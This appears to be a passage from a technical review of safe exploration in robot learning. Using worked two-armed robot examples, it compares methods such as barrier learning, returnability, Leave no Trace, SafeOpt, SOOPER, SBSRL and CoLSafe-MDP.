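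Mordoch and colleagues describe a method, SAM over Joint Actions (SAMoJA), that is safe without any assumption about interference. It treats every joint action as a separate command and permits only those that have already worked. The robot would never extend both arms, because no successful record contains that joint action. With ten commands for each arm and the option of leaving an arm idle, SAMoJA would have to learn 120 joint actions separately. After the two trials with the warning light, MA-SAM can use the wrist command alone, but SAMoJA cannot, because the robot has never run that command alone. Mordoch and colleagues left SAMoJA out of their experiments for this reason, and because its models become too large when there are many agents.

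### Proposed remedies

Mordoch and colleagues suggest several compromises between assuming no interference and assuming nothing, but they don't test them. One is to assume that conflicts never involve more than two commands, so a set is safe once every pair in it has worked. This would help a team of twenty robots far more than a robot with two arms, because the two-armed robot has only pairs to learn anyway.

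Another suggestion is to record how many agents use the same object at once. If the records show only pairs of agents lifting the table, the planner would always assign two. The same approach could protect the arms if the designer declared the space between them an object that both extensions use. The records would never show both arms using it at once, so the planner would never send both. The designer would have to suspect that the space mattered, but would not need to know which commands collide.

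The learner could also check its own model for pairs of commands with contradictory preconditions or effects, and forbid each such pair from running together on the same objects. This check finds only conflicts among the listed preconditions and effects, so it would miss the swinging arms.

None of these methods can predict a new effect that arises only when commands run together. Mordoch and colleagues conclude that a learner has to observe every joint action that might have such an effect, or only those up to a certain size if the designer can justify that limit.

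### Delta debugging

Software engineers often look for the cause of a failure that has already happened. In *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) present a delta debugging algorithm for this called ddmin. Ddmin takes a set that causes a failure, such as the lines of a file that crashes a program, and repeatedly removes parts of it.

Like the halving search for hidden combinations, the algorithm first tests each half of the set and continues with a half that fails alone. If neither does, it splits the set into four parts, tests each part, and then tests the set with each part left out in turn. Whenever a smaller set fails, the algorithm continues from that set. If none fails, it divides the set into smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

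In one case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and ddmin reduced these to three. It also reduced an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the crash. The whole study took 139 automated tests and 35 minutes.

Unlike MA-SAM, ddmin does not assume that the elements act independently. It looks for a set of elements that are jointly responsible, which suits the two arms because neither extension causes damage alone. But ddmin shrinks the set only when a test fails again, so each reduction means another collision for the robot.

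Hildebrandt and Zeller work through an example with eight elements in which the failure needs elements 1, 7 and 8. They count 19 tests, of which three fail and two repeat earlier ones. In a simpler example with one responsible element, three of the five tests fail. Every failing test removes at least one element, so at most n − 1 tests can fail for a set of n elements. The total number of tests can reach n² + 3n, which is 460 for twenty commands.

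Zeller describes a variant with fewer failures in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft that expands on this work. The variant shrinks the failing set and also enlarges a set that works, until the two differ by as little as possible. For a line of web code that crashed Mozilla, ddmin ran 26 tests, eight of which failed, while the variant ran seven, two of which failed. However, the variant only identifies one element that turns a particular working set into a failing one, not which others in that set are also necessary. For the robot, it might identify the right arm's extension without separating the left arm's from several harmless commands.

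Building sets up one command at a time found a harmful pair with few harmful tests, and it can also find larger combinations. It again works if added commands never cancel harm and a harmful set always causes damage. Suppose a robot has run commands 1 to 8 together and suffered damage, and that commands 1, 7 and 8 are jointly responsible. The robot starts with command 1 and adds the others in order. Commands 1 to 7 are harmless together, so 8 must be involved. The robot starts again with 8 and adds 1, 2 and so on. Commands 1 to 6 are harmless together with 8, so 7 must be involved too. The robot then tests 7 and 8 together, which is harmless, and adds 1, which causes damage and shows that the combination is 1, 7 and 8.

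Building up takes 16 tests, one of them harmful, while ddmin takes 17 different tests from the same starting point, three of them harmful. In other cases building up can require more harmful tests, but never more than one for each command in the combination, plus one to confirm that nothing else is necessary. That limit does not depend on how many commands the robot started with.

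## What if the harm lies in the order of actions?

The searches described so far look for commands that cause harm when they run together. Harm can also depend on the order of commands. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives the example of taping a box shut before filling it. The two-armed robot's twenty commands form 160,000 sequences of four, but with a complete description of the state, the robot only has to learn which commands are harmful in which states. Even then, damage may appear several steps after the command that made it unavoidable, as in the gas turbine.

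Suppose one of the robot's arms slides along a rail towards the other, which is parked at the end. At each step the moving arm either speeds up or brakes, which changes its speed by 10 cm per step, and then moves at the new speed. It starts at rest, 155 cm from the parked arm, and speeds up three times, which brings it to state A in the table.

| State | Gap between the arms | Speed per step | If it brakes | If it speeds up |
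|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 cm | 30 cm | Stops two steps later, 65 cm away | Moves to B |
| B | 55 cm | 40 cm | Moves to C | Moves to E |
| C | 25 cm | 30 cm | Moves to D | Collides |
| D | 5 cm | 20 cm | Collides | Collides |
| E | 5 cm | 50 cm | Collides | Collides |

If the arm speeds up at A, it will collide even if it brakes at every step from then on. The damage signal stays at 0 for three steps, as the arm moves from A to B to C to D, and turns to 1 on the fourth.

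A dead end is a state from which no policy can rule out damage. B, C, D and E are dead ends, which Hans and colleagues would call supercritical. The point of no return is the last choice that could have avoided the dead end, here the choice at A. An irreversible action is one that no later sequence of actions can undo. It need not be harmful. If the tape is permanent, taping a full box is irreversible, but it may be what the owner wants.

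### Barrier learning

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, introduced a method called barrier learning, which carries the damage signal back to earlier choices. Castellano and colleagues later analysed it alongside their bandit rules. The learner keeps a number B(s, a) for each action a in each state s. All these numbers start at 0. After taking an action, seeing the damage signal d and arriving in state s′, the learner applies the update

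B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state. The logarithm is 0 if there was no damage and −∞ if there was. So the learner marks an action as unsafe, by setting its number to −∞, if the action causes damage at once or leads to a state where every action is already marked. It never removes a mark.

Suppose the arm speeds up at A in every run and afterwards chooses an unmarked command whenever there is one. In the first run it brakes at B, C and D, and collides. The robot marks only braking at D, because each earlier step led to a state that still had an unmarked command. In the second run the arm speeds up at D and collides again, so the robot marks that command too. In the third run the robot marks braking at C, because it leads to a state with no unmarked commands, but by then the arm is already at D and collides. In the next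 six runs the robot marks speeding up at C, braking at B, both commands at E, speeding up at B and finally speeding up at A.

Every run ends in a collision and adds one mark, so the robot needs nine collisions to learn not to speed up at A. It makes at least 30 unsafe choices along the way. If speeding up at A had caused damage immediately, one collision and one unsafe choice would have been enough.

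The robot could learn faster by reapplying the update to its stored records after each collision. It would then need five collisions, one for each "collides" entry in the table. If it also knew that speeding up is never safer than braking, a single collision after braking all the way from B would be enough. Braking fails at D, so speeding up must fail there too, which makes D a dead end. The same reasoning carries the mark back through C and B to A.

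Castellano and colleagues prove that the learner finds every unsafe pair of state and action in finite expected time. Their bound is

(L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. L, the lag, is the largest number of steps that damage can take to appear once the agent is in a dead end, which is three in the example. The logarithm comes from the same faulty step as in their bandit bound, and replacing it with 1 + log(|S||A|) repairs the formula. For the ten pairs in the table, the repaired bound is about 132 trials, four times what it would be without any lag. Exposure has the same bound, since an agent can't make more unsafe trials than trials.

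The proof assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time. This is easy in a simulator. On a real rail, nobody can place the arm 5 cm from a collision, moving at 20 cm per step, observe one step and then remove it.

### Separating safety from reward

The robot can learn these marks without knowing its task. Castellano and colleagues write the value of a policy as its expected reward plus a barrier term, which is 0 if the policy never causes damage and −∞ if it has any chance of doing so. No finite reward can make up for −∞, so the robot can discard every policy that uses a marked action and then look for the best of the rest. If its owner gives it a new task, the marks still apply. If collisions carried a fixed penalty instead, a large enough reward could outweigh it.

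Marks also take fewer trials to learn than rewards. A learner needs a number of trials proportional to 1/ε² to estimate rewards to within an error ε, while a single observation can be enough to mark an action.

Like the strict bandit rule, barrier learning eventually rules out any action with even a tiny chance of causing damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) is less strict. It allows a fixed amount of damage in each run and adds the remaining allowance to the state. The robot may then risk a light knock when it is allowed two more, but refuse the same risk when it is allowed none.

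Castellano and colleagues tested barrier learning on a simulated robot that moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. It can't brake and it turns gradually, so it has to start turning well before it reaches a wall. They divided its positions, headings and commands into 28,224 pairs of state and action, and let it learn the barrier over two million episodes. They then trained it to reach a goal with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. After both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes of this training, the robot reached the goal in all 100 test runs. A robot that used Q-learning alone, with a penalty of 100 points for a collision, reached it in 49.

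The comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes. Many of these must have ended in collisions, since the robot began with no marks and started each episode in a random state. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than it needed to, probably because each grid cell covers a range of positions, and the learner may mark an action for the whole cell when it is dangerous in only part of it.

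### Exploring only where return is likely

Barrier learning finds dead ends by entering them. Moldovan and Abbeel's returnability criterion, introduced earlier, instead uses what the agent already believes about its surroundings to keep it out of places it may not be able to leave. Written as a formula, the criterion requires an exploration policy π_o to have a return policy π_r for which

E_β E_{π_o} [ P_{π_r}(reach s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ.

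Here s₀ is the home state, S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and δ is the required chance of return. The formula averages the return policy's chance of success over the states the agent may have reached while exploring, and over the worlds it considers possible, weighted by its beliefs β.

Averaging over recall times can hide a disaster that is certain to happen unless recall comes first. If the chance of recall is one in a thousand at each step, a policy that does no harm for 2,302 steps and then enters a trap still meets the condition with δ at 0.9, because recall comes before the trap nine times in ten.

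Moldovan and Abbeel show that exact optimisation is hard by turning a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a journey. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "X is true, or Y is false, or Z is true". The solver must say whether any choice of true and false values meets all the conditions. In the journey, the way home crosses one barrier for each condition. Each barrier has three doors, one for each alternative, and a door is open only if its alternative holds. The agent considers all choices of values equally likely, so it has a chance of getting home only if at least one choice opens a door in every barrier. A method that could always tell whether a safe policy exists would therefore also solve the puzzle, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every case.

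Their practical algorithm replaces all the possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Without the penalty, the agent would be too confident, because an average world can contain a route back that exists in few of the possible worlds. In their terrain experiments, a move that succeeds with probability p carries a penalty of 2p(1 − p), so moves that the agent is sure about carry no penalty. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that meets the stricter condition.

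Moldovan and Abbeel first tried the algorithm on grids whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. In one grid, moving east would have revealed a lot of new ground, but if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five, the agent would have been unable to return. With δ at 1, the agent never made this move. In another grid, the agent avoided a move at first, then made it after going elsewhere and seeing a way back.

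When δ is 1, the agent can therefore never enter a pit it can't climb out of, however much it might learn there. It also never visits a safe place if it can't confirm a way back without leaving the area it is allowed to explore. A lower δ lets it enter some of these places, at the risk of not returning.

They also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5. The table shows how much each setting reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

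| Required chance of return, δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ set to 1, exploration was impossible on this map. These results come from one stretch of terrain, so the best value of δ could be quite different elsewhere.

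### Learned resets

Moldovan and Abbeel's planner needs explicit beliefs about the terrain. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces these with learned estimates so that a robot can practise for longer without a person putting everything back between attempts. The agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns the agent to its starting conditions. Before each forward action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards, which in the simplest case is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to intervene only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

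All the tests were in simulation. On a task where an arm pushes a puck, the agent needed half as many manual resets as one that was manually reset after every attempt, and it eventually earned as much reward. On a task where a robot runs on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

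Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still cannot recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

In more recent tests, Shaik and Venkataraman varied how hard it was to recover from mistakes while keeping the task the same. In one simulation, a region on the way to the goal pulled the agent inwards. When the pull was stronger than the agent's motors and the region was at its largest, an agent using *Leave no Trace* became permanently trapped in nearly every test run. When they weakened the pull so that the agent could escape, it was never trapped.

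They also tested a shield that estimates the chance that the agent can still recover and takes control when that chance is low. With a small trap, the shield reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. With a trap three times that size on their scale, it reduced the share only from 89% to 88%. A version that took the recoverable states directly from the simulator avoided the trap every time, so the failures came from the learned estimates or recovery actions.

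In a tabletop test, however, even information from the simulator did not help. The shield detected almost perfectly when a cube was about to fall off the table, but at one setting the cube fell in 95% of runs with or without the shield. By the time the shield gave its warning, the cube was already sliding towards the edge and the arm could not reach round to stop it, so the robot could only call for help.

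Researchers now also train robots that start with a large pre-trained model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a learned reset in the style of *Leave no Trace* worked no better for such a model than resetting the simulated scene every 32 tasks. Adding a check that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. The check reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so a real robot would need a camera-based substitute.

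No single method has replaced the learned reset. *SafeExplorer* trains a recovery policy beforehand from deliberately varied failure states, but this training itself requires many resets. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) runs the practice cycle without resets, using models that interpret images and text. Many real robots still depend on people. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and that human intervention made learning even more efficient. *ALOE* (2026) also relies on human supervision and names automated resets as the next step.

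### Returning home after doing harm

Eysenbach and colleagues start from the intuition that a sequence of actions is safe if the agent can undo it. This is plausible for damage that stops the robot from working, but much less so for harm to anyone else. Suppose the robot closes its arms on a technician's hand, opens them and returns to its rest position. If its state covers only its joints, the robot is back in its starting state, so the sequence counts as safe under the returnability criterion.

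A designer could add the technician's hand to the state, so that an injury would prevent a full return. But adding everything that might matter would rule out nearly all useful work, since the robot can't untape a box or reverse the wear on its gearbox. Somebody has to decide which changes the robot must be able to undo, and that requires knowing which changes are harmful.

Even a complete description would miss some harm. If the robot blocks a doorway for an hour and then moves away, the room is unchanged, but the people inside have lost an hour. The criterion requires only that the robot can get home when recalled, which it could have done at any time.

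*Leave no Trace* also treats every manual reset as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, though they did not test this.

Returnability therefore works better when it supplements a damage signal than when it replaces one. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also limit the probability of leaving a set of states and actions that a designer has declared safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* requires both a way back and that every state on the way out and back be safe in itself. To protect the technician, the damage signal would have to come from a sensor that detects pressure on a hand, because readings from the robot's own joints may be normal.

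## Can a robot explore its controls without damage?

A robot's controls include continuous settings as well as separate commands. One such setting is a gain, a number that determines how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Like commands, two gains can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the two-armed robot holds a box with both grippers. At each time step, each arm pushes the box towards its proper place by a distance equal to the arm's gain times the box's displacement. With the left gain at 1.2 and the right gain at 0, a box 10 cm out of place moves 12 cm, which leaves it 2 cm out on the other side. The next step leaves it 0.4 cm out, and it soon settles. The same happens if the gains are swapped. But with both gains at 1.2, the arms push the box 24 cm and leave it 14 cm out on the other side. The next step leaves it 19.6 cm out, and the swings keep growing until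 something breaks.

Each step multiplies the box's displacement by 1 minus the sum of the gains, so the box settles only if that sum is between 0 and 2. With the left gain at 1.2, the box loses 80% of its displacement per step when the right gain is 0, 60% when it is 0.2 and 40% when it is 0.4. A robot that doesn't know the rule can still raise the right gain a little at a time and stop when it sees this percentage falling. It can't approach extending both arms this way, because there are no intermediate steps between extending one arm and extending both. It also needs a graded score like this percentage, because a damage signal would stay at 0 for all these gains and give no warning.

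Learning from nearby settings works only if the score cannot drop suddenly. Researchers usually express this as Lipschitz continuity, which means the scores of two settings differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the settings. If L is 1 and one setting scored 0.8, every setting within 0.3 of it must score at least 0.5.

### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting while trying never to test one that scores below a safety threshold. Someone has to give it at least one setting that is known to be safe. It then fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts a score for every setting, together with a standard deviation that is small near the tested settings and larger further away. The following steps come from a version in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian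 Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015):

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores measured so far.
2. For every setting, calculate a lower and an upper bound, which are the predicted score minus and plus β standard deviations.
3. Count a setting as safe if its lower bound is at or above the threshold.
4. Among the safe settings, pick out those that might have the best score and those whose test might add new settings to the safe set.
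5. Test whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and start again.

The original algorithm also uses a Lipschitz constant, L. It adds a setting to the safe set if the lower bound of a setting already in the set is at or above the threshold after subtracting L times the distance between the two settings.

Suppose the robot keeps its left gain at 1.2 and tests how far it can raise the right one in steps of 0.1. The score is the share of the displacement that the box loses per step, and the threshold is 0.2. Before any trial, the model predicts a score of 0 for every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the model, the scores of two settings a distance d apart have a correlation of ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is 0.5. The robot sets β to 2 and measures scores without noise.

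The first trial, with the right gain at 0, scores 0.8. The model now predicts 0.8ρ for every other setting, with a standard deviation of 0.5√(1 − ρ²). For a right gain of 0.2, ρ is 0.92, so the prediction is 0.74, the standard deviation is 0.19 and the lower bound is 0.35. That setting joins the safe set, but a gain of 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.12 and stays out. The robot tests 0.2, the safe setting with the largest standard deviation, and the score is 0.6.

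| Right gain | True score | Lower bound after testing 0 | Lower bound after also testing 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.14 |

The second trial lowers the predicted score at 0.3 from 0.67 to 0.47, because the scores are falling. But it also cuts the standard deviation there from 0.27 to 0.04, so the lower bound rises and 0.3 becomes safe to test. The robot can continue this way until it nears 0.6, where the true score reaches the threshold.

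Berkenkamp and colleagues reported the first use of this kind of algorithm on a real robot, a small drone with four rotors. They tuned two gains that set how strongly the drone tilted in response to its position error and its speed. In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre. They allowed 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to crash the drone. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly, and lowering them further would have made the drone unstable.

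The algorithm kept its first three tests close to the starting gains, then tried gains further away. After 30 tests it had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and none of the tests scored below the threshold. The same type of optimiser without a safety rule would have started with gains that make the drone unstable. Still, 30 tests without a failure are limited evidence of safety. Even if the tests had been independent and equally risky, which they were not, the risk per test could have been as high as 9.5%.

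### Guessed smoothness

The robot's success with the box depended on a good guess of the length scale. If it had assumed a length scale of 2 instead of 0.5, the lower bound for a right gain of 1.0 would have been 0.24 after the first trial. The robot would have tested that gain next, and each swing of the box would have been 20% larger than the last. The first trial could not have revealed the mistake, because it measured only one score.

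The choice of β matters just as much. In the theory behind SafeOpt, a commonly used formula is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here R measures the noise, γ is the most the data could have reduced the uncertainty, and δ is the accepted chance that a bound fails somewhere. B is an upper bound on the "RKHS norm" of the true score function, a number that is higher for functions that are larger or vary more sharply than the model expects. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of skips this formula and uses a rule of thumb, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. The drone experiments used 2. A fixed β removes the guarantee, and the researcher can't tune it by trial and error because that would cause the accidents it is supposed to prevent.

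To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They set β to 2 and fitted a Gaussian process to 10,000 sets of noisy data from each function. On average, the true function went outside the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, though the number varied greatly between functions. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the data came only from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered inputs from −2 to 2. In a more direct test, they ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. This shows that the rule of thumb can fail badly, but the failure rate on one artificial function can't be used to estimate the risk to a drone.

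One of the two remedies Fiedler and colleagues propose is to calculate β properly, using newer formulas that give tighter bounds. The user still needs to know B, which the researchers consider very difficult because ordinary engineering knowledge does not translate into a value for it. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on B.

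The other remedy, an algorithm called LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose tests, so a bad model can waste trials but not cause harm. For the box, suppose the designer knows that L is 1 and that no measurement is off by more than 0.05. The first score of 0.8 then proves that the right gain is safe up to 0.55, because 0.8 − 0.05 − 0.55 = 0.2.

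*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It estimates the norm from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) also estimates the norm during the search, and warns that too high an estimate makes the algorithm overcautious while too low an estimate may make it unsafe.

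Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating the Lipschitz constant L from data, because the measurements have to be safe before the estimate exists. Estimating the norm has the same problem. A robot's early data come from settings near its safe starting point, where the score may change slowly, and they show a sharp drop elsewhere only if something else links the two regions. Assuming such a link in a proof doesn't make it exist. But L has a practical advantage because it is a maximum rate of change, which an engineer can sometimes work out from the physics of the machine.

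Fiedler and colleagues also point out that SafeOpt checks combinations of settings one by one on a grid. With 100 values for each gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. They offer a variant that handles a moderate number of settings. They advise against SafeOpt-type methods for robots that can crash a few times without damage, since bolder exploration may find better settings.

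### Staying safe for ever

SafeOpt can switch to any setting it has approved, whatever it tested before, but a moving robot can't jump straight to an arbitrary position and speed. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that a safe state is useful only if the robot has a safe path to it and away from it.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* makes this requirement precise by defining a feasible zone as a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions. Every state in the zone must satisfy the safety limit, and every state that the paired action might lead to must also be in the zone, with at least one action that keeps the robot there. A robot that stays in such a zone can remain safe forever. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion, this does not require the robot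 to be able to return to its starting state.

The outcomes a robot must allow for depend on how much it knows. Suppose one arm is sliding along its rail at 30 cm per step towards the parked arm. Braking actually reduces its speed by 10 cm per step each step, but the robot knows only that the reduction is between 5 and 10. In the worst case the arm needs another 75 cm to stop, so braking is in the feasible zone when the gap is 95 cm but not when it is 60 cm, even though the arm would actually stop within 30 cm. If the robot brakes at 95 cm and sees how quickly the arm slows down, it may be able to add the shorter gap to the zone. A more accurate model therefore enlarges the zone, which lets the robot collect data for its model in more situations.

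The paper's algorithm, SEE, alternates between calculating the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to improve the model. The robot can safely try everything within the zone, so SEE replaces each set of possible next states there with the one that occurred. Outside the zone, it deletes any possible next state that would break the Lipschitz limit given the data from inside. The paper also proves that the zone cannot grow unless the model becomes more accurate somewhere outside it. Since all the data come from inside, improving the model outside requires some kind of continuity. A cautious robot can therefore extend a range of gains but not a list of unrelated commands.

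The process stops at an equilibrium, where the zone can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger zone. In a simulation of an object with whole-number positions and speeds, the final size of the zone changed abruptly with the assumed Lipschitz constant, whose true value was 1.73.

| Assumed L | Rounds until the process stopped | Share of the largest possible zone found |
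|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16% therefore stopped nearly all exploration. The initial model mattered too. When it was exact for only one state-action pair, the robot found only 0.04% of the zone. On a simulated pendulum with the standard settings, the process stopped at 52% even with a suitable start. No experiment violated a constraint, but all were in simulation and had no random outcomes. The paper advises designers to start with a high L and lower it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true value. But a designer who doesn't know that value has no clear sign of when to stop.

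Even a perfect choice of L would not help the robot find a safe region that is cut off from its starting point. Suppose the workbench resonates when an arm swings at medium speed but stays steady when the arm swings slowly or fast. A robot that starts slowly and extends its safe range a little at a time will stop before the resonance and never learn that fast swings are safe. Someone who already knows that the second region is safe would have to restart the robot there.

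### SOOPER

Most recent methods for complicated machines start with a policy that is safe but performs poorly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that gets this policy from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER tries a bolder policy and switches back to the safe one when the risk becomes too high.

Safety here means keeping the expected total cost of each run within a budget. Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes the bold policy's action once and then follows the cautious policy. The forecast is deliberately pessimistic, with a penalty wherever the learned model of the machine is uncertain. For example, suppose the two-armed robot has a budget of 1 and has used 0.3. If a fast swing has a forecast of 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the robot may swing. If the model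 is less certain and the forecast is 0.8, the total is 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over. (The real calculation also gives later costs less weight.)

The bold policy learns inside the model, where collisions do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. The agent can do better only by finding a route that earns more without triggering the takeover. It also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. When the real robot follows the resulting policy, it collects data about those places, so the penalty shrinks and the rule permits more.

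Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of runs. Earlier methods of this kind often began by exploring without regard to reward, so they could guarantee only the performance of the final policy.

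These proofs require known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the machine's dynamics, the kind of assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticise. From every state, the cautious policy's expected cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. If exploration takes an arm into a position it can leave safely only with a skilful movement, the cautious policy must already be able to make that movement.

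In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks in place of a Gaussian process and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The guarantee then depends on whether that disagreement reliably indicates the model's errors. SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller issued 60 commands a second, and delays in the steering and position measurements made the task harder. Across five training runs, the car eventually earned about twice the reward of its cautious policy, and the reported cost stayed within the limit throughout. A limit on total cost is weaker than a ban on collisions. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without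 resets between runs as future work.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties like SOOPER's can make a robot too cautious and that its exploration bonuses need careful tuning. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws several possible models of the machine and requires the policy to keep predicted harm within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If nine models predict that the robot's arms will pass each other and one predicts a damaging collision, SBSRL rejects the movement, even if the average prediction is acceptable. After each run, it adjusts any model whose predictions fall outside the bounds that the new data support.

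SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that the policy must encounter in each run. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the robot follows it. Exploration ends when no safe policy could meet the minimum, because every safe policy is then well understood.

The safety proof works if at least one of the sampled models is close to the real machine. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds if the number of models M satisfies

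M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of variables that describe the machine's state, B bounds the norm of the error in the initial model, and φ grows as the designer demands a closer match. Even if φ is left out, which makes the result too low, two variables with B at 2 and δ at 0.05 need 163 models. Six variables need about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. A robot that uses fewer no longer has the proof, much like one that runs SafeOpt with β at 2.

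The full guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot follows while learning keeps the expected cost within the budget. The final policy is also nearly as good as the best one the robot could reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe policies. The guarantee doesn't cover better policies that lie beyond an unsafe region, as the fast swings do in the resonance example.

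With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within its limit in two simulated tasks, over five training runs of each. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then used neural networks to train a race car, starting from recorded drives and using the same 60 commands a second. The limit applied to the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, so a car that brushed a tyre lightly could still count as safe. In three training runs, the car earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average estimate of this energy loss lost more energy in collisions.

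### A cheaper estimate of safety

Gaussian processes also slow down as data accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as much computation. This is a problem for a planetary rover with a small computer, the example Murali and colleagues use to introduce the September 2026 method CoLSafe-MDP.

CoLSafe-MDP divides the ground into cells and estimates the safety of each cell by a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance λ. It keeps running totals for every cell, so a new measurement changes only the totals nearby, and the update time doesn't grow with the amount of data. The error bound for each estimate is Lλ plus a noise term, where L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly safety can change with distance. More measurements reduce the noise term but not Lλ, because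 safety can differ by that much between places λ apart. A cell counts as safe if the bounds and L show that it is, and if the rover can get there and back through safe cells.

The proof covers every step rather than an expected total, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. This guarantee requires a known Lipschitz constant, a safe starting area, and complete knowledge of where each movement leads. The method would therefore not suit a robot that is still learning how its arms move, but it would suit the two-armed robot if that robot knew where each command puts its arms and could measure the gap between them.

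Murali and colleagues simulated a rover on terrain data from Mars and counted slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. They compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, an older method based on Gaussian processes.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time to compute the exploration phase | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |
| States certified as safe | 1,979 | 674 |
| Average reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

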